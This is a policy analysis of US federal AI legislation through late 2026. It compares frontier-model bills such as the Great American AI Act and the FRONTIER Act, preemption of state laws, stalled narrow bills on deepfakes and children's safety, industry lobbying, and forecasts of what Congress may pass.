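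The AI industry was not united behind a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that it was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so quickly. A safety group objected that the three-year override proposed in the House in June 2026 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

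This is a strong case against a moratorium, but it does not permanently rule out a federal ceiling. If Congress passed rules as strict as California's and let states enforce them, residents of most states would gain protection. The remaining dispute would be whether states could respond to new dangers before Congress did, and Congress's record on spam and privacy gives little reason to expect it to update the rules quickly.

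### Does preemption help or sink a deal?

Preemption gained KOSA some support in June 2026. It won Meta over, and Blackburn said the White House had signaled support for the bill's duty of care, which House Republican leaders reject. Those leaders were the main obstacle to KOSA and also wanted to override state AI laws, so a trade was a reasonable idea.

Pairing children's online safety rules with an override of state AI laws lost more votes than it gained. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) already had more than enough co-sponsors to end debate. Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* reports that adding the override put at risk the support of Democrats and of Republicans who defend states' powers, and that Senate Majority Leader John Thune had warned that many senators were worried about "not trampling" on the states. The House's children's package,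 by contrast, won over Democrats such as Frank Pallone after its sponsors changed it to allow stricter state laws instead of barring them, and made other concessions.

The talks also delayed the NO FAKES Act, because Blackburn did not ask the Senate to pass it until they had failed.

Attaching preemption to a bill on another subject is therefore a poor strategy. Preemption may work better in a bill that regulates the same companies and activities as the state laws it would replace, which is close to Cochrane's condition. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators were trying this, with a draft that combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

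## The broad federal AI bills of 2026

In the summer of 2026, members of both chambers were writing bills that would regulate the companies building the most powerful AI models and stop states from doing the same. The most detailed were a discussion draft and a later bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Senate leaders were negotiating their own version in September, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligent AI. None of these had become law by early December.

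### The June draft and the companies it covers

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support this one, according to LawAI, a legal research group. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act for comment, with the support of two more members from each party. The 269-page draft also covers cybersecurity, research and the effects of AI on jobs.

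Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a developer's duties depend on its revenue and the computing power used to train its models. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. A "frontier developer" has trained or begun to train such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A "large frontier developer" is one with more than $500 million in such revenue.

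Suppose three companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The first had $40 million in revenue last year, the second $80 million and the third $2 billion. Under the draft, the first would have no duties as a developer. The second would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the federal government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. The third would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire outside auditors. California's law has no revenue test for its basic duties, so it covers the first company too. The draft would block that law without replacing those duties for the first company.

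These rules require little of businesses that only use AI models, and McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that many organizations were overestimating the draft's effect on them. A developer that broke the rules could owe $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is most of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, but less than 1 percent for one with $50 billion in revenue.

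### How the audits would work

A large frontier developer would have to hire an "independent verification organization" within a year of enactment and every six months after that. These organizations would be private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, and would have to give it access to staff, records and systems.

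The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. The second check goes further than the laws in California and New York. Thirty days after the audit, the developer would tell the Center what it had done about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would give a signed opinion on whether those steps were enough. If new information undermined a favorable finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it.

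The draft defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. Its thresholds for a catastrophe match those in California's SB 53. Read literally, the balancing test is weak for very useful models. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass despite a 9 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster.

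The enforcement is also weaker than the audits. A developer could be fined for failing to hire an auditor or for denying it access, but the draft sets no specific penalty for rejecting a recommended fix, though the Center could write rules on when fixes are mandatory. The auditors' reports would be exempt from public records requests. The audit and framework duties would expire three years after enactment, so each developer would go through only four or five audits unless Congress renewed the duties.

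### Which state laws the draft would freeze

For the same three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, such as setting training goals, training it, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people sell and use AI after release, and apply general laws and ordinary injury law.

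Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office lists five state laws the June draft would affect. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which the draft does not distinguish from preemption. The other two are California laws. In the table, the June draft entries for these five laws follow that document, and the remaining entries are interpretations of the two texts. The last column covers the FRONTIER Act, the shorter bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July.

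| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Frozen | Mostly overridden |
| California AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Frozen | Probably survives |
| California SB 942, on marking AI-made content | Partly frozen | Probably survives |
| Companion chatbot laws | Mostly survive | Survive |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |

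American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the line between developing and using a model is hard to draw. Suppose a state requires chatbot companies to test, before release, whether their product encourages self-harm. A company could argue that the draft lets only the federal government regulate testing before release. The state could answer that its law regulates the sale of a product. A court would have to decide, possibly after the three years had run out.

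The freeze also covers laws about any AI model, however small, while the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. The freeze would start immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal framework. Large developers, which California already requires to publish a framework, could therefore have no such duty for up to a year.

### Why critics rejected it

Ten days after the draft was released, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft fell short of what was needed.

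Safety groups objected mainly to the override of state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

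By Steinhauser's test, the draft does well on frontier safety because it would require more frequent audits than Illinois does and would check the quality of a company's framework. It does badly on training data and content marking, where it would replace state requirements with voluntary guidelines and a pilot template for documenting models. Steinhauser also said, correctly, that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, but the draft would leave most of those laws in place.

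The workforce provisions offer unions little. Employers would have to say in mass layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and estimate the share of job losses it caused. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, most of the rest is grants, surveys, forecasts and studies, including one on help for workers displaced by AI. None of these provisions limits how an employer may use AI. State laws that do, such as California's new limits on firing workers by algorithm, would probably survive because they regulate use.

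### The sponsors' reply and the FRONTIER Act

In a joint op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors answered that policy on AI "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Trahan's office argued that the federal government could carry out the frontier rules better than states, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. They could sue for the same penalties, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the release, calling the draft "an encouraging first step" that would not address every problem.

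On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as one part of the June draft. The 74-page bill leaves out the draft's workforce and cybersecurity provisions. Roll Call had reported that political objections were holding up the cybersecurity renewal in the June draft, so leaving it out removed one obstacle to passage. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and others, and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

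The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish model reports and report safety incidents, now within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed auditor to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are adequate.

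A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move into a higher group. A lab that had spent $5 billion on training but not yet sold anything would therefore need no framework or audit. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if cheaper training made smaller models dangerous.

The bill also narrows the override of state law to three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly lets states protect minors. But the override has no expiry date, which safety groups might like even less than a three-year freeze. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it is unclear whether obligations under a law already in force, such as California's, count as new. The sponsors clearly mean to replace such laws, since Obernolte's office says the bill would create a uniform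 standard and prevent a patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

The largest addition is a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model. If an auditor finds, for example, that a released model gives people practical help in making a dangerous virus, and considers the danger imminent, the auditor must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional suspension order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem, but immediately if there is no time. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.

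A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary could follow it with a final order lasting 90 days, and could renew that order by showing that the danger remains. The model could be offline for about four and a half months before the first renewal. The company could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, but before then courts could review a provisional order only if the company raised a constitutional claim. Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face ten years in prison.

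The same section would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Developers might accept the Secretary's power in exchange for that protection.

### The Senate draft

The Senate negotiators are John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Stan, summarizing Reuters' interviews with Senate aides and others, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government, and no text was public.

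Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess to focus on children's safety bills, then said in September that he might hold one. He could schedule the markup himself, but he had also blocked the NO FAKES Act and led the failed 2025 push for a moratorium on state AI laws. Thune decides what reaches the Senate floor, so his involvement removes an obstacle that stopped many narrow bills.

| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
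|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | All developers above 10^26 operations | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, audits every six months | The same, with audits that depend on revenue and AI spending | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Enforcer | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | The same, plus the Commerce Secretary | Federal government |
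| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Not public |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders | Power to block a release |
| Effect on state law | Three-year freeze on laws about development | Permanent override on three subjects | Override, details not public |
| Sponsors | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | The same six | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiating |
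| Furthest stage | Released for comment, June 4 | Referred to committee, July 23 | Under negotiation in September |

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The article argues that the list of traits would cover systems people already use.

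The definition is likely to be the first obstacle for any ban, because one broad enough to stop superintelligence early may also cover ordinary products. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. That version would be easier to explain, but lawmakers would still have to distinguish those systems from the AI tools engineers already use to write code.

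### Disputes carried over from the narrow bills

The argument over what counts as a companion chatbot closely resembles the one over what counts as developing a model, because in both a company's duties depend on whether its product falls under the definition. Computing power and revenue are easier to measure than whether a chatbot simulates friendship, so a developer can usually tell which rules apply to it.

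The duty of care divides the House and Senate on these bills, as it does on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The Senate draft would impose one, while the House texts would require companies to write safety frameworks and submit to audits. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks is closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to its SB 53. The free-speech objection to KOSA's duty should be weaker here, because preventing a model from helping to build weapons threatens much less lawful speech than deciding which posts might harm a teenager.

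Narrow and broad bills face the same fight over preemption, but sponsors of the broad bills can offer more in return for it, because the House texts would impose stricter duties on the largest developers than the states do. The sponsors also avoided the dispute over private lawsuits that defeated the privacy bills, because neither text gives people injured by a model a new right to sue its developer.

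### Disputes that are new

The Senate negotiators disagree most over who should test the models. Klobuchar wants any deal to require developers to work with government experts on testing, while the House texts rely on private auditors. Government testers could use classified information about weapons and would not depend on developers for income, but the government would have to hire many more of them. The June draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Center and let it pay experts more than normal government salaries.

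Private auditors could grow faster, but each would want the developer to hire it again. To counter that incentive, the House texts would let the government revoke auditors' licenses, though they would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits if a model they approved causes a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act deals better with the shortage of qualified firms because it delays the licensed assessments until a year after the first auditor with spare capacity gets a license. The June draft sets a fixed deadline whether or not any such auditor exists.

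National security gives supporters of federal control a better argument than they had on deepfakes or chatbots. The White House says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A state attorney general is badly placed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon. But this is a stronger reason for federal testing than for overriding state disclosure laws, which could also give the federal government information.

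Competition with China is the other new argument. Erin Houchin, who supports the House texts, repeated Trump's argument that differing state laws would hold American companies back. The same concern could lead some members to oppose giving the government power to halt American models. The FRONTIER Act would in principle cover a Chinese company that offers a frontier model in the United States, but the Commerce Secretary could do little about a model that a foreign company had already released for anyone to download.

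## What separates the bills that passed from those that stalled

Of nine narrow bills on deepfakes, children's safety and chatbots, and the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. These ten measures are better evidence of why federal AI legislation stalls than the broad AI bills of 2026, which are too new.

### The cases side by side

Where sponsors reintroduced a bill in a later Congress, the table gives its best result in either one.

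| Measure | Remedy | Best committee vote | Floor votes | Who stopped it | Dispute over state law | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime; takedown | 49–1, House Energy and Commerce | Senate unanimous consent; House 409–2 | Nobody | None of note | Passed alone, after leaders cut it from a spending bill |
| DEFIANCE Act | Private lawsuit | No House markup | Senate unanimous consent, twice | House Judiciary chair and Speaker | None of note | Alone; also filed as a defense bill amendment |
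| NO FAKES Act | Private lawsuit; takedown | Voice vote, Senate Judiciary | None | Ted Cruz | Partial ceiling | Alone, after a White House package failed |
| KOSA (Senate) | Duty of care | Voice vote, Senate Commerce | Senate 91–3 (2024) | House leaders; Rand Paul | Little in the bill itself | Aviation bill, budget bill and White House package all failed |
| KIDS Act (House) | Required policies and default settings | Party-line vote, House Energy and Commerce | House 267–117 | No Senate vote | Ceiling, later changed to a floor | Package of 12 bills |
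| GUARD Act | Ban for minors; crime | 22–0, Senate Judiciary | None | No public opponent; no floor time | None of note | Alone |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental controls | Voice vote, Senate Commerce | None | No public opponent; no floor time | None of note | Alone |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban; candidates can sue | 9–2, Senate Rules | None | Republican objection, then no markup | Republicans objected | Alone |
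| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Labels on ads | 9–2, Senate Rules | None | Republican objection | Republicans objected | Alone |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Override of state laws | No separate vote | House 215–214, in the budget bill; Senate removed it 99–1 | Democrats and a few Republicans | The whole purpose | Budget bill |

Committees approved at least eight of the ten, and five passed a chamber, counting the moratorium. Most of them therefore stalled after getting through committee, where bills usually die.

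### Committee chairs

The DEFIANCE Act, which never got a House markup, is the strongest evidence that committee chairs stall bills. Cox and McCubbins's theory in *Setting the Agenda* seems to fit. They argue that the majority party has controlled the House's agenda since 1890 and uses that control to keep bills it dislikes off the floor.

Republican objections to a bill's substance better explain why the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) stalled, because House Republican leaders openly dislike its duty of care. It is harder to believe that Republicans dislike the substance of the DEFIANCE Act, since almost all of them voted for a law against the same abuse. The chair is also not the only obstacle. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, holds Speaker Mike Johnson solely responsible.

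A committee chair's support is also not enough to get a bill passed. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and moved his own CHATBOT Act through it, but the bill has had no floor vote. The GUARD Act and the NO FAKES Act also left committee without a recorded vote against them.

### Definitions and free speech

Vague wording gives a bill's existing opponents something to object to, but it rarely seems to create opposition. Unclear definitions did the most damage to the election bills, where the Rules Committee's senior Republican complained about them and no Republican voted yes. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed almost unanimously even though its takedown section may not clearly cover deepfakes, and the GUARD Act got a 22–0 vote even though lawyers could read its definition as either including or excluding a general AI assistant.

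Civil-liberties opposition also only partly explains which bills stalled. The best evidence for it is the NO FAKES Act, which Cruz blocked with an argument about satire that free-speech groups had already made. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed over the objections of many civil-liberties groups, and the DEFIANCE Act stalled despite support from two of them, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Fight for the Future, the latter of which calls the bill a model of good AI legislation.

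The groups' objections mattered when a legislator with the power to stop a bill took them up and kept to them. Cory Booker took them up against the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024 but later gave way. Cruz has kept to them, though his record suggests that free speech is only part of his reason. He wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act without any way to contest a removal, then blocked a bill that has one. He could fairly reply that satire deserves more protection than nonconsensual sexual images.

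### State law and the second chamber

The moratorium is the clearest failure over preemption, and the KIDS Act gained Democratic votes after its sponsors let states pass stricter laws. But allowing stricter state laws is not enough to get a bill passed. The DEFIANCE Act would allow them, and it has not become law. Preempting state laws also does not always prevent a bill from passing. The CAN-SPAM Act overrode most state spam laws, and the Senate passed it 97 to 0 in 2003.

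Disagreement between the House and Senate is a good explanation for why KOSA stalled, but not for most of the other bills. Five of the eight stalled narrow bills never got a vote in either chamber, so there were no passed versions to reconcile. The House has no competing version of the DEFIANCE Act. Chambers with different texts can also settle quickly, as they did with the CAN-SPAM Act, which President Bush signed 25 days after the House passed its own version. Those negotiators had a deadline because California's much stricter law was due to take effect in January, while KOSA's negotiators have had none except the end of each Congress.

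### Lobbying and election money

Technology companies have spent heavily on lobbying while these bills waited. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent from about $4.7 million a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that six large companies had 307 lobbyists at the start of the year, more than one for every two members of Congress. It also reports that Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI set spending records in 2025.

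The companies and their investors also paid for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the election.

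This money plausibly stops bills. The one AI bill that became law was endorsed by the platforms it regulates, while companies resist KOSA's duty of care and most private lawsuits. One person can stop a bill at many points in Congress, which favors interests that only need to block legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

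Steinhauser overstates it, because the industry is divided. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that $21.3 million of the two networks' $50.7 million in primary spending went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent against him, but he lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety.

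Lobbying and election spending also fail to match the results in other ways.

- The DEFIANCE Act would not let victims sue platforms, and OpenAI endorsed it. It stalled anyway.
- Leading the Future launched in August 2025. KOSA and the DEFIANCE Act had already stalled in the House in 2024, so its spending cannot explain those failures.
- Overriding state AI laws is a main aim of the pro-industry network, as Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported, and Congress rejected or dropped it three times in 2025 and 2026.

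Election spending could still influence members of Congress through fear, an effect that voting records would not show. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and the AI industry copied this model. That fear should be weaker after November. Most Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost, according to Stan, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that voter anger about data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress. But Sledge found before the election that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, so the defeats are a limited test of what the money could do.

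Lobbying disclosures cannot show whether industry influence decided which bills passed either, because companies report the subjects they lobbied on but not which side they took. On the available evidence, industry influence explains what bills contain better than it explains whether they get a vote. It probably helped keep a right to sue platforms out of the TAKE IT DOWN Act and a duty of care out of the House's children's package.

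### Floor time

Political scientists have a different explanation, under which a bill can stall even if no one opposes it. Adler and Wilkerson argue in *Agenda Setting in a Problem-Solving Legislature* (2013) that Congress spends most of its limited time on "compulsory" issues, such as renewing programs that are about to expire or responding to major events. All other issues are discretionary and compete for the remaining time. Their *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* builds on Jack Walker's 1977 study of the Senate, which found that senators have little choice over most of what they debate.

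By this measure, every narrow AI bill is discretionary. If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act, no program closes and no agency runs out of money, so lawmakers can leave the bill until next year even if they all agree that chatbots endanger children.

A shortage of floor time is a poor explanation for why bills stall in the House. Suspension of the rules allows 40 minutes of debate per bill, so all nine narrow bills in the table would need six hours. House leaders could find six hours in a two-year Congress, and when they don't schedule a popular bill, it is by choice.

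Once a senator objects to a bill, its passage depends on floor time. The GUARD Act, KOSA, the CHATBOT Act and the NO FAKES Act would together need about a month if each met an objection. To stall a bill, an objector therefore only has to make it take more time than the majority leader will give it.

Sponsors can get around this problem by attaching a discretionary bill to legislation that Congress has to take up. Adler and Wilkerson cite the political scientist John Kingdon, who found that policy advocates do best when they attach their ideas to issues already on the agenda. He found that renewals, major events, elections and presidential attention create these openings. Congress created the 2022 right to sue over intimate images by attaching it to the renewal of an expiring law. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to deepfakes, but it has no expiring law to attach to. This is the closest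 comparison in the record, because the two measures address nearly the same harm with nearly the same remedy and differ in whether they had such a law available. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had another of Kingdon's openings, the president's attention.

Must-pass bills are not a guaranteed route to passage, as the attempts to attach KOSA and the override of state AI laws showed. This route may also do little for sponsors with little influence. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues found in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that the members who are good at passing their own bills are also the ones who get text into other members' bills.

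### Does the remedy matter more than the harm?

Among bills about the same harm, the proposed remedy affected how far each one got, at least on sexual deepfakes and children's online safety. Congress passed a criminal ban and a takedown rule for sexual deepfakes, but not a right to sue. On children's online safety, the House passed a bill requiring platforms to adopt certain policies but has refused to vote on a duty of care.

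On elections and the protection of minors, the less restrictive bill did no better than the ban. The ban on deceptive AI content in elections and the election labeling bill drew the same 9–2 vote and the same Republican objection, although labels restrict speech much less. A ban on companion chatbots for minors and a parental-control bill both left committee easily and then waited for floor time.

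The type of harm also matters when the remedies are similar. Congress accepted notice and takedown for sexual images but not for cloned voices and faces, where a platform might remove political satire. Still, the remedies differ. The NO FAKES Act would let individuals sue and would expose platforms to as much as $750,000 per work, about 14 times the maximum civil penalty for one violation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), it would also require platforms to build new systems for monitoring content.

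A bill's remedy predicts whether it will pass somewhat better than the harm it addresses does, probably because the remedy determines who will have to pay, and therefore who will lobby against the bill. The remedy also influences which committee receives the bill, as it did with the two deepfake bills. Bills that create a crime or a duty enforced by officials seem easier to pass, but the evidence for this comes largely from one law.

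### What ten cases can and cannot show

Because only one bill passed, anything unique to the TAKE IT DOWN Act looks like the cause. It had the First Lady's support, endorsements from large platforms, teenage victims in the hearing room and a lead sponsor who became a committee chair. The table cannot separate the effects of these factors, but it does show that some were not enough on their own. For example, the moratorium failed despite presidential support, and KOSA has stalled despite victims' campaigns.

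The counterexamples are also weak evidence that preemption matters little. Suppose a dispute over state law cuts a committee-approved bill's chance of passing from 20 percent to 10 percent. That would be a large effect, but four out of five bills without such a dispute would still fail. The DEFIANCE Act's failure shows that preemption is not the only obstacle, but gives little indication of how serious an obstacle it is.

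The ten cases are not independent either, because the same few people appear in many of them. Cruz sponsored two of the bills, led the push for the moratorium, blocked a fourth measure and decided when KOSA got its markup. Amy Klobuchar was a lead sponsor of four. If Cruz had lost his seat in 2024, several of the outcomes might have been different in ways that no general theory of Congress would have predicted.

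The table's focus on famous bills also distorts the comparison. The American Action Forum's list, which POGO cites, has at least 99 AI bills from this Congress, and about half aim to reduce harms. The table's ten measures include only eight of this Congress's bills. Most of this Congress's other AI bills probably never had a markup, and bills tend to attract coverage only after they pass a committee or a chamber. The table therefore understates the importance of committee chairs. Among all AI bills, a chair who does nothing is almost certainly a more common obstacle than a senator who objects on the floor.

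The bias also leaves out successes, because AI provisions that became law inside the defense bill drew little attention and none is in the table. Including them would strengthen the case that the legislative vehicle matters, and might show that some ideas from stalled bills have already passed under another name. A fairer test would track every AI bill introduced in one Congress to its last recorded step and search the text of new laws for its provisions, as Casas Salleras and colleagues did for bills on all subjects. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI bills.

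## When federal AI legislation may pass, and in what form

Congress will probably write limits on AI chip exports into law within weeks, and will more likely than not pass a narrow law on a harm from AI by January 2029. A broad law on testing and disclosure has roughly a one-in-five chance of passing by then, and a licensing system or a ban has about a one-in-thirty chance. Probabilities in this section without a named source are this reference's own estimates.

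### Two ways to read the stalled bills

If bills that almost everyone supports stall, a bill that divides the parties should have a harder time passing. A broad bill has to get past the same chairs, party leaders and individual senators as a chatbot bill, but more committees can claim jurisdiction over it and more companies have a reason to fight it. Privacy legislation followed this pattern, as Congress has passed laws on narrow subjects such as video rentals but no general privacy law.

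A broad AI bill may be easier to pass than a narrow one because it can give each side something it wants. A ban on companion chatbots for minors offers AI companies nothing they want, but a broad bill can offer them preemption of state laws, and its supporters can demand audits or a duty of care in return. Floor time should also be less of a problem than it has been for the GUARD Act, because party leaders make room for bills they have negotiated themselves.

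Past attempts favor the first inference. Trading preemption of state laws for federal rules worked for spam in 2003, but it failed for privacy in 2022 and 2024 and for AI in the summer of 2026. Email marketers needed a federal law before California's took effect. AI developers face no such deadline and can already comply with the state frontier laws, so they have little reason to accept strict federal rules in exchange for preemption.

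### What the defense bill may carry

The defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027 is the last bill that could realistically carry AI measures in this Congress. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed it, but only a committee had approved the Senate's version, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

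In July lawmakers moved three chip-export measures into the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes all three. The AI Overwatch Act would bar companies from selling China any chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

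House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three when Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. It was the first time Scott had signaled support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The measures could still be dropped. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them, Mills (2026) reported in September in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. With White House backing, Nvidia got a similar measure cut from the defense bill in 2025. Public opinion favors the sponsors. In a December survey, 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

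Export controls have succeeded where bills on deepfakes and chatbots have not, partly because they fit a defense bill and partly because the chair with jurisdiction agreed. The negotiators also made concessions, such as letting the Dutch company ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission instead of banning the servicing outright.

Other riders have weaker support. A bill from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that recklessly facilitated it. It is in a package of amendments to the Senate's defense bill (Mollenkamp 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). It is not an AI bill, and it would have to survive objections from House chairs, so its chance of passing is perhaps one in four. The DEFIANCE Act, filed as an amendment in June, has a smaller chance. Earlier in the year, senators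 also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but it may not be in the final text.

Congress can attach a rider to a bill on an unrelated subject. The previous year's defense bill extended survivor benefits to the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). The original benefits bill had 175 House cosponsors and no industry opposition.

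### What changes in January

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control on January 3, 2027. In a letter on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the party "could hold as many as 56 seats" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). Even with 56, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). These polls are weak evidence of whether a bill will pass, since many of the stalled narrow bills were also popular.

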